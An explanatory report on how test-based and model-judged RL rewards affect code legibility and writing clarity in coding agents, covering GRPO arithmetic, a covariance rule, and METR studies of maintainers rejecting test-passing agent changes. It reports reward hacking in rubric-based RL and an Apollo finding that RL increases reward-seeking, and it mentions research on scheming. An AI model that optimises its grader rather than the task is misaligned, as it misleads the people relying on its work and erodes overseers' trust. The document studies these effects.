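# How test-based and model-judged rewards shape the code quality and writing clarity of AI agents

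## How agents are rewarded for code and writing

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools. A coding agent opens the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step, sometimes for more than a hundred turns, before it submits a change. Companies train such agents in stages. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. It then usually learns to imitate examples of good work. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

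Scoring has to be inexpensive because training requires so many scores. The batch sizes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about five million outputs while training R1-Zero, a model for mathematics, programming and similar problems. Human reviewers could not read that many. Developers therefore commonly score code by checking whether it passes automated tests and, because prose can't be run, have a second language model grade it. Neither score directly measures whether a person can maintain the code or follow the text.

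### One training step

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe how they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with downloadable weights, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. All three work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data.

At each step, the system draws 16 tasks and starts eight attempts at each one, all from the same prompt and files but in separate sandboxes. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ: one may repair a parser, while another may add a special case in code that runs before it. When an attempt ends, a script runs the task's checks on the final files and returns a score from 0 to 1. The training algorithm compares the eight scores and adjusts the model's parameters to make everything in the higher-scoring attempts more likely and everything in the lower-scoring ones less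 likely. The run took 108 steps, or about 13,800 attempts.

The comparison within a group comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. If G attempts at one task earn the rewards r_1 to r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

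```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

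Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If a passing attempt contains the right fix plus forty unnecessary lines, the update reinforces each token of those lines as strongly as each token of the fix.

Implementations vary. Mehta and colleagues use GSPO, a variant that keeps the formula above but works with the probability of the whole attempt rather than of single tokens. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who train models for the Chinese company Xiaomi, subtract the mean but skip the division in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. One reason to skip the division, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the weight of tasks on which the attempts score almost the same. Without the division, however, a hard task with a few successes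 among many failures counts for less.

In all these variants, the model learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with pass-or-fail rewards and a 5% chance of success per attempt, this would happen to 66% of groups. *WEAVE* (2026), which also trains code agents in groups of eight, counts the computing spent on such groups as wasted. Dong and colleagues point out that two attempts that pass the same tests get the same advantage, even if one is a focused repair in the project's own style and the other adds needless complexity or changes code outside the request.

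GRPO in its original form also contains a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The penalty compares the model being trained with a reference, a fixed copy of the model usually taken from the start of training. For each token, the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of the reference model's probability to the trained model's, and subtracts β(ρ − log ρ − 1) from the quantity that training maximises. That expression is zero where the two models agree and grows as they diverge in either direction. Training therefore favours a departure from the reference only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. This should keep unrewarded habits, such as sensible variable names, roughly in place, with a stronger effect when the coefficient β is larger. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the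 latest model every 400 steps. Mehta and colleagues use no KL penalty.

### How tests score a repository task

A repository is the full set of a software project's files, with their history. The standard way of scoring an agent's work on one goes back to Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, who collected 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects. Each task derives from a real pull request, meaning a proposed change, that the project's maintainers had accepted. Each of these pull requests resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after the human fix and kept two sets:

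- **Fail-to-pass** tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. They check that the problem is gone. The median task has one.
- **Pass-to-pass** tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the change broke nothing. The median task has 51.

The agent gets the problem report and the old code. A script then applies the agent's change, runs both sets of tests, and counts the task as solved only if every test passes.

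One task, from the documentation generator Sphinx, shows what such tests catch. Sphinx formatted a section of its pages wrongly when a particular setting was on. A model edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, so a test that switches the setting off failed. Such tests do not assess style, and Jimenez and colleagues noticed that the models aimed to solve the exact problem stated with little regard for the conventions of the surrounding code. They warned that generated code is often less readable than what people write.

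SWE-bench has little room left to measure improvement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, reports a top score of 97.00% on its best-known subset in September 2026. But its test design is still used for rewards. The repository tasks of Mehta and colleagues have the same two sets of tests, with partial credit. The reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass, and it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. For example, an attempt that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests earns 0.25 if it passes every pass-to-pass test, while an attempt that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns zero.

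*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for code by their source. Some come from tools, such as a compiler, a test suite, or a measure of how much of a program the tests run. Others come from comparison with a reference solution, which helps when the output is a fragment that cannot run or when running a large project's tests is impractical. A third kind comes from a learned model that scores qualities such as usefulness or readability. Masud and colleagues advise developers to build on tests where they exist and to use learned scores to refine code that already passes.

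### Where no test exists

Developers can't test an explanation or an agent's summary of its changes by running it as they would code. Instead, they use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks another model's outputs.

In the pairwise format, the judge receives a request with two answers and decides which is better. DeepSeek used this format to build the helpfulness reward for R1, the successor of R1-Zero. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. The developers averaged the verdicts, threw out pairs without a clear winner, and trained a separate reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. That model scores any new answer with a single number, as GRPO requires.

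A judge can also grade a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the technique, includes a prompt for rating an answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. This kind of rating leaves the judge to decide most of what counts as good.

A rubric, a written list of criteria, pins more of it down. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked on medical and scientific questions, where correct answers have many parts and no program can check them. They had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, starting from a reference answer. In one version of their method, a judge marks each criterion c_j as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

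```
r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)
```

The weights w_j were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose an agent's report on a bug fix is graded on whether it names the cause (1.0), states which behaviour changed (0.7), avoids abbreviations the reader has not met (0.9) and gives an example (0.3). A report that fails only the abbreviation criterion earns 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. A pass-or-fail test is the special case in which a program checks a single criterion.

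Models trained with a rubric specific to each question scored up to 31% higher (relative) on a benchmark of medical conversations than models trained with plain 1-to-10 grades. In this setup, the judge was given the whole rubric and produced one overall grade. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse than question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

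*Writer-R1* (2026) applies the method to open-ended writing. Its judge awards points on each criterion and comments on strengths and possible improvements. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, and the comments don't affect it. If the scoring call fails, the text receives 0.4 regardless of its content.

A rubric score is still a proxy, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the quality wanted. The score also depends on the judge. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed but changed the judge, training produced a meaningfully different model. Judges also have biases, such as favoring longer answers.

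### What maintainers and readers need

The 2023 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides software product quality into nine characteristics. One of these, maintainability, is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. Kadam applies the standard to model-written code and concentrates on two components of maintainability: analysability, which is whether a maintainer can find the part that needs changing and foresee the effects of a change, and modifiability, which is whether the maintainer can make the change without introducing defects. Kadam assesses both by looking at naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation. The standard places correctness under a different characteristic, functional suitability.

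The comprehensibility of prose is how easily and accurately the intended reader can understand it. The evidence for it is whether the reader can then answer a question about the text, act on it, or notice a mistake in it. Text can be fluent, short or correct and still be hard to understand. A paragraph can run smoothly and leave an engineer unable to say which file changed, and cutting a report by half saves no time if the missing half contained the definitions. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the required format, and the model became very good at competition mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

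People can find code easy to understand and still misunderstand it. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, which tested a metric called Cognitive Complexity. The metric correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it, but the results were mixed on whether it correlated with how correctly they understood it.

### Two functions with the same reward

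Kadam's metric is one of many that static analysers compute. These programs inspect code without running it and report complexity, style faults and likely defects. They often report cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which equals the number of decision points plus one.

Suppose a calendar library wrongly gives February 1900 29 days. (Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them.) The fail-to-pass test demands 28 days for that month. The pass-to-pass tests check that February 2000 still has 29, that April has 30, and so on. One attempt produces this:

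```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    """Days in a month (1 = January) of the Gregorian calendar."""
    if month == 2:
        is_leap_year = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
        return 29 if is_leap_year else 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
    return 31
```

Another produces this:

```python
def days_in_month(y, m):
    return (28 + (m + m // 8) % 2 + 2 % m + 2 * (1 // m)
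            + (m == 2) * ((not y % 4) - (not y % 100) + (not y % 400)))
```

Both versions return the right number for every month of every year, so they pass all the tests, earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage. Suppose a maintainer later has to add the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. In the first version, the name `is_leap_year` marks the line to change. In the second, the maintainer has to work out which term encodes the century rule, and that `2 * (1 // m)` corrects January.

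Here the reward doesn't depend on how legible the function is, so training doesn't directly favor a more legible version over a less legible one. Legibility can still change if it is correlated with something the reward does measure.

Adding a penalty for cyclomatic complexity would make the reward depend on a measure of legibility, but for this pair it would favour the second function, which is harder to read. That function has no decision points and scores 1, while the first scores at least 3 (tools differ in which conditions they count).

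Actual rewards show both faults. R1-Zero mixed languages when it was trained with a reward that omitted readability. For R1, DeepSeek added a term equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. That term covers only one part of readability, so English reasoning full of undefined shorthand would still earn full marks on it. Test-based rewards also measure correctness imperfectly. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a change can pass every supplied test and still introduce bugs that the tests don't cover. Kadam reports that pass rates on the older HumanEval benchmark fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests eighty-fold. More tests of behaviour can repair that fault, but they can't distinguish the two functions above, which give the same answer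 for every valid date.

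## How training changes a quality that no reward measures

Training will change how common legible attempts are if they pass the tests slightly more often than cryptic ones, or if they lose a little reward for being longer. A short calculation gives the direction and speed of the change.

### The covariance rule

Take a single prompt, and let π_0(y) be the probability that the starting model answers it with output y. An idealised version of RL multiplies each probability by exp(η·r(y)), where r(y) is the reward and η is the amount of training so far. It then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one again:

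```
π_η(y) = π_0(y) · exp(η·r(y)) / Z(η)
```

Let q(y) be any trait of the output, written as a number. It could be a reader's grade for clarity, or simply 1 if the variable names are descriptive and 0 if they aren't. As η grows, the logarithm of π_η(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], where E[r] is the current average reward (this term comes from differentiating log Z). An output therefore becomes more likely if it earns more than the average, much as in GRPO. Multiplying that rate by π_η(y)·q(y) and adding up over all outputs gives the rate of change of the trait's average:

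```
d/dη E[q] = Σ_y π_η(y) · q(y) · (r(y) − E[r])
          = E[q·r] − E[q]·E[r]
          = Cov(q, r)
```

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to earn more reward, and negative when they tend to earn less. Clarity therefore rises under a test-based reward if clear solutions pass more often, perhaps because a model makes fewer mistakes with variables it has named well. Clarity falls if clear solutions earn less reward, for instance because long comments use up an agent's token allowance before it can submit. If clarity and reward are unrelated, training has no systematic effect on clarity.

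Training can increase clarity even if clarity doesn't cause the higher reward. Suppose that attempts that begin by reading the project carefully pass more often and also tend to match its style. Training will then make that style more common, although no test depends on it. If the model finds a way to pass without the careful reading, training no longer encourages the style in this way.

For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of outputs have, the covariance takes a convenient form:

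```
Cov(q, r) = p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)
```

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and is zero when p is 0 or 1. A model that never writes docstrings can't learn to write them this way, however much reward they would bring, because none of its attempts contains one to reinforce.

Evolutionary biologists have used a version of this rule, called the Price equation, for decades. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a trait's average as Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ), where θ is the trait, w is relative fitness, and Δθ is how much the trait changes within each type. The first term is the change that comes from types becoming more or less common. The second term is zero in the derivation above because each type is a fixed piece of text, whose clarity can't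 change.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) warns that the Price equation accounts for change but predicts nothing by itself. The prediction above also assumes that training reweights outputs by exp(ηr), which only some policy-gradient methods do. Ordinary gradient ascent on a simple table of output scores, for example, changes the scores of common outputs faster than those of rare outputs with the same reward.

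Some evidence suggests that training changes language models largely through reweighting. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* tracked distinct reasoning patterns during RL and found that each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable. The model improved mostly because training changed how often it used each pattern. A pattern's style would then become more or less common along with the pattern.

Training can also change clarity by chance. Suppose four of eight attempts are clear and four pass, with no connection between the two. In 34 of the 70 equally likely arrangements, the passing attempts are unevenly split between clear and unclear, and the update pushes clarity up if most of them are clear or down if most are unclear. These pushes tend to cancel over many tasks, but after a run of them in one direction, nothing brings clarity back unless training includes a KL penalty or some other restraint.

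### What a small length penalty does

A KL penalty leads to the same exponential formula, with 1/β in place of the amount of training η. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model is proportional to π_0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). This makes it possible to work out when training should stop.

The following numbers are invented. A model has two ways of solving a task, and both pass. It writes the clear solution, of 60 tokens, with probability 0.6, and the terse one, of 30 tokens, with probability 0.4. The developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every token, to save computing costs. The clear solution now earns 0.94 and the terse one 0.97. At the optimum, the odds of terse to clear are:

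```
(0.4 / 0.6) · exp(0.03 / β)
```

With β = 0.01, the exponential is about 20, the odds are 13.4 to 1, and the model writes the terse solution about 93% of the time. With β = 0.04, the exponential is 2.1 and the model does so about 59% of the time. A 3% difference in reward can therefore make a minority habit nearly universal or only moderately more common, depending on β, which developers usually choose for other reasons, such as keeping training stable.

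Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did for R1, weakens the restraint further. If training reaches the β = 0.04 optimum and the developer makes that model the new reference, the same length penalty acts again from the new starting point. The terse share rises from 59% to 75%, then to 86% after another replacement. Without a KL penalty, the share keeps rising toward 100%, and a smaller length penalty only slows the rise.

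The effect on clarity can also reverse during training. Suppose that early on the clear solution passes 50% of the time and the terse one 40%, because clear code helps the model avoid errors. After the length penalty, the clear solution's average reward is 0.44 and the terse one's is 0.37, so clarity rises. Later the model has improved and passes 98% of the time in either style. The clear solution now averages 0.92 and the terse one 0.95, so clarity falls. A developer who checked the code only in the early phase could reasonably conclude that the reward was good for clarity.

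### Why GRPO can magnify a tiny difference

These calculations use the raw reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which changes the result a great deal when every attempt passes. Suppose a group of four contains two clear and two terse solutions from the example. The mean reward is 0.955 and the standard deviation is 0.015:

```
clear:  (0.94 − 0.955) / 0.015 = −1
terse:  (0.97 − 0.955) / 0.015 = +1
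```

If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, the difference and the standard deviation both shrink a thousandfold, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantages do shrink once the differences are about as small as that constant. In the covariance rule, dividing the reward by its standard deviation replaces Cov(q, r) with the correlation of q and r times the standard deviation of q. Shrinking the penalty has no effect because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the reward differences. The KL penalty doesn't scale with the rewards, so a coefficient of 0.04, which held the terse share to 59% when the gap was 0.03, now has to counter a gap of 2.

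Failed attempts weaken the effect of a length penalty. In a group of eight, for example, three clear and three terse attempts might pass while one of each fails, with the same 0.001 penalty on all of them. The standard deviation of the rewards is now 0.43, nearly all of it due to the failures. Clear passing attempts have an advantage of 0.54 and terse ones 0.61, so the update reinforces both. This gap of 0.07 is about a twenty-ninth of the gap in the group where everything passed. A length penalty therefore has much more influence on tasks the model has mastered than on tasks it still often fails. Style will probably change fastest where pass rates have stopped improving.

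Two variants of GRPO handle such groups differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares what they do with the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does not divide by it, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages in the group of four would be −0.015 and +0.015, in proportion to the penalty. A DAPO-style filter would drop the group if it used only the test results, since all four attempts pass, but would keep it if it used the total reward, since the totals are not all equal.

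Response length can change even without a length penalty. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this favours longer wrong answers because the penalty for failing is spread over more tokens. Dr. GRPO also corrects this, and the paper recommends it to developers whose models write longer and longer responses without getting more accurate.

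*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division with a learned reward model, whose scores are fine-grained but noisy. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one slightly higher, the division enlarges that difference into an advantage of order one. The model trained without the division won more comparisons on two benchmarks of general helpfulness and produced more varied outputs. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise, as with a reliable pass-or-fail check. A length penalty combines the two situations, since it adds a fine-grained term to a pass-or-fail reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under the division, the minimum error in the update from a prompt grows as the variance of that prompt's rewards shrinks.

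A minor reward term can also dominate training when every attempt in a group fails. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents trained with GRPO on a task reward plus a small bonus for predicting well. When all attempts in a group failed, they received the same task reward, so subtracting the group mean removed it. The remaining differences came from the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scaled them up to full size. The agents collapsed into behaviour that was optimal for prediction. Comparison runs with the same penalty but no bonus never collapsed, which points to the bonus as the cause.

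Such collapses aren't inevitable. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, scored each suggestion by the share of up to 40 people who had named it. With the division, a suggestion that one person had named could get the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on length trained without trouble. The study therefore treats the fortyfold magnification as a worst case.

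*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that these choices hardly mattered. It trained a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics for 80 steps, using four variants of the algorithm, and their final accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. But it compared the variants by accuracy, which may miss other differences. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trained a model to forecast events, the division left the accuracy of the model's top choice about the same, but the model's stated probabilities became steadily worse because they were too extreme. Similarly, a change in the algorithm that leaves the test pass rate the same may still change how legibly the passing code is written.

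### Trait Selection Decomposition

Researchers have mostly argued about such effects without estimating their size. One person might expect RL to make a model more deceptive because deception is sometimes rewarded, while another expects honesty to survive because it is the simpler habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for quantifying these effects. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Teun van der Weij and three colleagues there developed TSD with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several RL pipelines.

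TSD examines why some traits of a model become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. Apollo is most concerned about misaligned traits. If developers can identify the pressure that makes such a trait spread, they can change that pressure instead of training the trait away afterwards. A companion post argues that remedies based on this understanding are more likely to keep working as RL methods change. This broader agenda is Apollo's, and the co-authors at other organizations don't necessarily share it.

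TSD is meant to explain the rate of a trait, which for a yes-or-no trait is the average E[q]. The covariance rule therefore explains the same quantity for the simplest possible training process, where the only pressure is the difference in average reward between outputs with and without the trait. Real pipelines add other pressures, such as the KL penalty, the rescaling in GRPO and the effects of training on other tasks. Decomposition is useful because these pressures can oppose each other. If the share of commented code stays level over a run, comments may have no bearing on the reward, or a gain from fewer bugs may be cancelling a loss from the length penalty. Removing the length penalty would make comments more common only in the second case.

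The same analysis could be applied to qualities other than misalignment, such as clarity. A developer could have people grade the clarity of a few hundred outputs from an early stage of training and compare the grades with the rewards. This would take far less grading than rewarding clarity directly, which requires a grade for every output. The comparison has to be made within each task, because GRPO compares attempts only at the same task. Easy tasks tend to get both cleaner code and higher rewards, so pooling all tasks could show a positive covariance that has no effect on training. With 400 graded outputs, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and under GRPO's division a smaller correlation could still matter over thousands of updates. The grades would also have to measure clarity well, and the difficulty of doing that is what led developers to use proxies.

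Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists an earlier Apollo finding, from July 2026, that production RL increases reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. Developers presumably don't mean to reward this trait, but the covariance rule makes the increase unsurprising, since a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will tend to score higher.

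### Habits that carry over

The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes terse code more likely in one project changes weights that also affect how the model writes code in other projects, or writes emails.

For a small update, the effect on another context is the product of two gradients. Let g_r be the direction in which training on code moves the weights to raise the reward, and g_q the direction that would most increase clarity in explanations written for people. Then:

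```
change in average clarity of explanations ≈ step size × (g_q · g_r)
```

The dot product of the two directions is positive if the changes that raise the reward on code also make explanations clearer, negative if they make explanations less clear, and zero if they don't affect clarity. Training on code can therefore change how clear explanations are even if no explanation is ever rewarded.

A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Let the log-odds of a terse output be a + s for code and b + s for explanations, where s is a weight that both share. Training applies the length penalty from the earlier example to code alone, with β = 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation. Every update moves a and s by the same amount and leaves b unchanged. The log-odds for code rise by 3, which takes the terse share from 40% to 93%. Half of that rise comes from s, so the log-odds for explanations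 rise by 1.5. If 10% of explanations were terse before training, 33% are terse afterward. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm computes it only on training outputs, which contain no explanations.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance how much two contexts share. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. If that holds for coding agents, a habit learned where only a machine reads the output could spread to places where people read it, provided the two situations share features that are salient to the model. The commands an agent writes for its own tools and the code it adds to a project are both code, so a habit could plausibly spread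 from one to the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes compressed code in its tool calls, and similar code has turned up in its commits.

It is hard to predict how training one behaviour will change others. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research group trained models to show more or less of one of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured how all 24 changed. The group then invited outsiders to predict the results. The best outside entry reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured changes, or 0.28 if the predictions it left blank are counted as no effect. The highest attainable score was 0.85. The group trained its models on example outputs, not with RL, so the links it found may not hold for agents that learn from test results. Still, the forecasts were only modestly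 better than chance even though the forecasters knew which tendency the training had targeted. A developer using a length penalty or a test suite would first have to find out which tendencies the reward favours.

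## Human reviewers grade work that scored well automatically

Asking a project's maintainers to review code changes that passed the tests is a direct way to learn what a test-based reward leaves out. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 pull requests from AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened to remove those whose tests would reject valid fixes. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed, even after adjusting for how often they reject human work.

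### How the maintainers reviewed the changes

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models pass those 95 at close to the same rate as the full set.

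METR took the changes from runs already collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Five models had produced them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR counted any change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so the maintainers mainly reviewed changes that had passed. To check this assumption, METR also showed them 31 failing changes from 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one task.

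The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each problem was still open. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for not accepting it. METR told them that humans had written some of the changes, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might remember a human change that the project had merged, or recognise habits typical of AI code. Maintainers also saw the same problem several times with different solutions. METR spread these over separate rounds and found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

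Unlike in an ordinary review, the maintainers had no automated checks, such as style checks, because these don't work on old versions of a project. This could have helped or hurt the agents, since a maintainer might miss a fault that the checks would have caught, or reject a change over a fault that an agent could have fixed after an automatic warning. METR made the review easier on the agents by removing leftover debugging files and by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

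### Adjusting for how strict maintainers are

To provide a baseline for the agents' acceptance rate, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged as the official fix, some of them years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

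METR divides every acceptance rate by the rate for human changes. It reports the gap between tests and maintainers both with this adjustment (24.2 percentage points) and without it (34.9 points). Taken together, those two figures imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58 of every 100 tasks and that the maintainers accepted its change on about 23. All the human changes pass the tests, so the test score stays the same after the adjustment:

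```
tests:        58 / 1.00 = 58
maintainers:  23 / 0.68 = 34
gap:          58 − 34   = 24
```

The division assumes that maintainers reject good agent changes as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the human changes and approved them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjusted score for agents is too low. The baseline also rests on only 47 changes, and METR's margin of error does not include the resulting uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for the baseline runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, so sampling error in the baseline would not eliminate it.

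The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had its own reviewers, so the spread could reflect differences between reviewers as much as differences in the code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. Agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

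Much of the training described earlier bases its reward on the same kind of test. If the 100 attempts in the example had been training attempts, 58 would have earned full reward, but by the adjusted figures a maintainer would send back 24 of those 58. METR did not train any models, so its comparison can't show that test-based rewards caused the faults. The models might have picked up the same habits from the code they first learned to predict.

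Forecasts based on test scores contain the same error. METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judge success. For GPT-5, it falls from 39 minutes to 2. Most SWE-bench tasks take similar amounts of time, so these estimates involve some extrapolation, and METR relies only on the finding that the difference is large.

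### Poor quality or wrong behaviour

More thorough tests would close the part of the gap caused by missed bugs but not the part caused by poor quality, so the size of each part matters.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt per task, leaving out those in which the agent had found the human solution online. None of the 15 remaining changes was ready to merge.

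The reviewers marked each change for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

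Of the four changes that passed, one behaved incorrectly and all four had quality faults. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so the changes might have been acceptable in a less demanding project.

In the last four rows, quality faults were about as common among changes that passed the tests as among those that failed. Under the covariance rule, this suggests that a reward based on these tests would have had only a weak effect on quality, in either direction. But four passing changes are far too few to measure that effect, and the table pools different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

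In one of the stdlib-js tasks, the agent's code has a fault that no test could detect. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. Its version computes the number of visible characters as the number of breaks between them plus one, then includes a special case for zero characters. That number can't be zero, so the special case never runs, but a maintainer would still have to read it and work out that it does nothing. The agent also wrote its own helper to find the breaks, whereas the human author called a counting function already in the library.

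The March study found a more even mix of problems. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure of the core behaviour. All three occurred, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

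So bugs and quality faults each account for a good deal of the gap, in proportions that vary by model. The March figures probably understate how common quality faults are, because a change with both a bug and a confusing structure counts only once, presumably under the bug. The maintainers had also agreed to ignore missing tests, the only fault that all four passing changes had in August.

### Whether the gap is closing

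The agents in the March study had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining quality problems. An agent that omits documentation may only need a reminder, although most of the changes in the August study had several faults.

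The models in the March study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and both their test scores and their acceptance rates rose over that period. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error is 5.5 points, and METR calls this weak evidence. When METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

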